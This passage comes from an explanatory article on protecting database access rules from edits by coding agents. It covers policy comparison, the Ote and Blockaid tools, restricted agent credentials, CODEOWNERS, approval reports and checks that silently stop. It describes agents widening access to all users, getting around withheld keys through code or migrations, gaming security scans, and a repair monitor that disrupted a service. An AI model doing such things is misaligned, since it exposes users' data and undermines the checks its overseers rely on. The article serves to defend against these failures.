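Functions would be the hardest part, because a PostgreSQL function can contain arbitrary code that no solver can fully analyse. A cautious tool could treat an unchanged function as an unknown that returns the same result in both versions, and send any changed function to a person for review. The tool would also have to cover data that the policies depend on, because an agent could fix the bookkeeper's page without changing any policy, by adding every user to her firm in the `members` table.

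A team can get part of the benefit with much less work by running the queries of Ana, Ben and the visitor before and after each migration and printing every caller-row pair that has become readable. For an allow-all policy, the list would have eight lines. Unlike a solver, this comparison can't prove anything about callers or rows outside the test data, but it accounts for grants, functions in policies and every other feature because PostgreSQL computes the answer.

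### Policies hidden in application code

When an ownership filter sits inside a server's query, there is no policy to compare. *Extracting Database Access-Control Policies From Web Applications* (Zhang, Bali and colleagues, 2026) describes how to recover one from the code. Their tool, Ote, runs an application's request handlers on small invented databases and records each query with the conditions that led to it. A solver then changes one condition at a time so that the next run takes a different path. Ote merges the results into a list of SQL statements that express rules about what a user may read, such as "an instructor can view all grades for the course".

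For the invoices application, comparing lists extracted before and after the agent's repair would show that users' read access had widened from their own invoices to any invoice. A reviewer wouldn't have to notice that `and owner_id = $2` had disappeared from one line of a long diff.

The researchers tried Ote on six handlers in each of three real applications. Extraction took between one and five hours on a cloud machine with 176 virtual processors and produced lists of 24, 134 and 144 statements. Extraction is too slow to run after every edit by an agent, but a team could run it overnight.

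Comparing effects can reveal faults that a reviewer could miss when reading the code. Autolab, a platform for university courses, should stop students from downloading their earlier exam submissions. Its code contained a check for this, but none of the extracted statements mentioned it. Years before, the researchers themselves had written `exam?` instead of `exam` in a library's settings, so the check never took effect. A reviewer who looked at the check would have found nothing wrong with it.

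Zhang and colleagues note, among other limits, that Ote works only with Ruby on Rails, covers reading but not writing, and can miss queries. No tool could extract a complete and exact policy from every program. Someone who knows both SQL and the application also has to review the policy Ote extracts, and many people who build software with agents know neither.

Once a team has an approved list, it can also enforce it. *Blockaid* (2022), an earlier tool from the same line of research, sits between the application and its database. It uses solvers to decide whether the policy permits each query, given what earlier queries have returned. With such a tool in place, Ben would still not get Ana's invoice if an agent deleted the ownership filter. The request would fail with an error, and the agent might then try to loosen the new policy.

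### Credentials that can't change a policy

Every defence so far depends on files or settings that an agent might edit, so it matters what the agent is able to change. In PostgreSQL, an agent connected as `postgres` can rewrite any policy. A developer can give it a weaker login on the development database:

```sql
create role coding_agent login password '...';
grant anon, authenticated to coding_agent;
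```

This role owns no tables, so `create policy` and `disable row level security` both fail. It can still run queries as Ana, Ben or the visitor, which makes diagnosis easier because the agent gets the same empty list as the browser. The role can impersonate any user, so it doesn't belong on a production database. OWASP advises giving agents short-lived credentials for the task at hand and keeping production credentials away from them.

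Withholding a secret from an agent doesn't stop it from writing code that uses the secret. An agent can write `process.env.SUPABASE_SERVICE_ROLE_KEY` into the invoice route, and the code will work on a server that has the key. The owner can prevent this by giving the key only to the programs that need it, such as the nightly maintenance job, and running the invoice page without it.

The agent can also write a migration that the deployment system then applies with full rights. On GitHub, a CODEOWNERS file can name the people who must approve changes to particular folders, and OWASP recommends using one for sensitive files. To protect access checks, the file should cover the migrations, the access tests, the list of public tables, the settings of the automated checks and CODEOWNERS itself.

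This works poorly for ownership filters, which are scattered through code that agents routinely edit. A team can move its queries into one protected folder or turn on row-level security as a second check.

### What an approver needs to see

Approval helps only if the reviewer notices the problem. OWASP describes a common failure in which reviewers concentrate on the change they asked for and miss edits to other files. With a loosened access check, the harmful line may be the change the developer asked for, so even a reviewer who reads every file has to understand what that line does.

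In Shen and colleagues' experiment, human administrators made far fewer insecure repairs when a report listed who would gain access. An approval request could include the same information: "This change lets every logged-in user read all invoices. Until now, users could read only their own." This text should come from the policy comparison or the tests, not from the agent, whose description of its own policy may be wrong.

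Requiring approval delays even correct repairs, so the bookkeeper can't see her colleague's invoice until somebody responds. If the tool asks about everything, people stop reading the questions, and OWASP notes that many developers already run agents in a mode that accepts every action automatically. AWS presents its policy comparison as a way to reduce this burden, since a security team can approve conforming policies automatically and inspect only the others. In the bookkeeper's case, a team that compared each policy with "members of the firm only" could approve `same_firm` at once and hold back the allow-all policy.

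Koul and colleagues propose that when a security scan fails, the agent should correct its code and repeat until the scan passes. This suits faults with a clear fix, such as a password in the source code. But repeated failure messages made agents cheat more often in ImpossibleBench, and an agent that can't find the narrow policy may look for one that only passes the scan. The loop needs a limit, after which the agent hands the problem to a person.

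That person may not be a programmer. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice, including scheduling and payroll. Agents wrote the code and did most of the technical review, but she decided which lessons became permanent project rules and which changes went live. The agents had no access to production data.

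She could judge a page by trying it in staging, a private copy of the application, but she couldn't see whether an audit had run. An owner can check access rules in staging too, without reading any SQL, by logging in as Ben and trying to open Ana's invoice. The test has to use Ben's account because Ana's page looks the same to her under a strict policy and a loose one.

### Checks that silently stop

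The healthcare platform built up many tests, monitors and audits, and Ferris and Bonilla found that several of them gave false reassurance. One audit stopped running without producing a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so missing checks weren't counted. Some backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had happened but not that a usable backup existed.

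Suppose the same happened to the tests for Ana and Ben. If the 8 negative checks stopped running and the 4 positive ones passed, the report would show 100%, even though an allow-all policy would also have passed. It should show 4 of 12. The line `select plan(3)` in the database test guards against this by declaring how many results to expect, so pgTAP reports a mismatch if only two arrive. This doesn't help if nobody runs the file, so the deployment system should require a recent result before continuing.

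A test can also run every time but be unable to fail. The operator tested her tests by recreating particular faults and confirming that the tests caught them. A developer can do the same for access checks, using the edits that agents make as the faults. For example, the developer can apply the "any logged-in user" policy to a scratch copy of the database and run the suite. The visitor's test should still pass and Ben's should fail. If both pass, the database probably holds no one else's invoices for Ben to find. If both fail, the suite probably connects as a role that bypasses the policies, so every caller gets every invoice.

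Agents that review other agents' work should be treated with the same suspicion. On the healthcare platform, the reviewing agents started without the first agent's conversation, but they belonged to the same family of models, so they could share its blind spots. Ferris and Bonilla studied one operator and one platform, and they don't claim that the operator's methods reduced defects or made the platform secure. Their examples are useful mainly as a list of ways checks fail.

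A monitor that had permission to act caused the most damaging failure. It mistook legitimate long-running work for a fault, and its repeated attempts at repair disrupted the service. Similarly, a team that automatically reverses every policy change it hasn't approved could lock the bookkeeper out again each time someone fixed her access. It is safer to let the check block a deployment or alert a person, and to leave the repair to someone who can find out what the owner wants.
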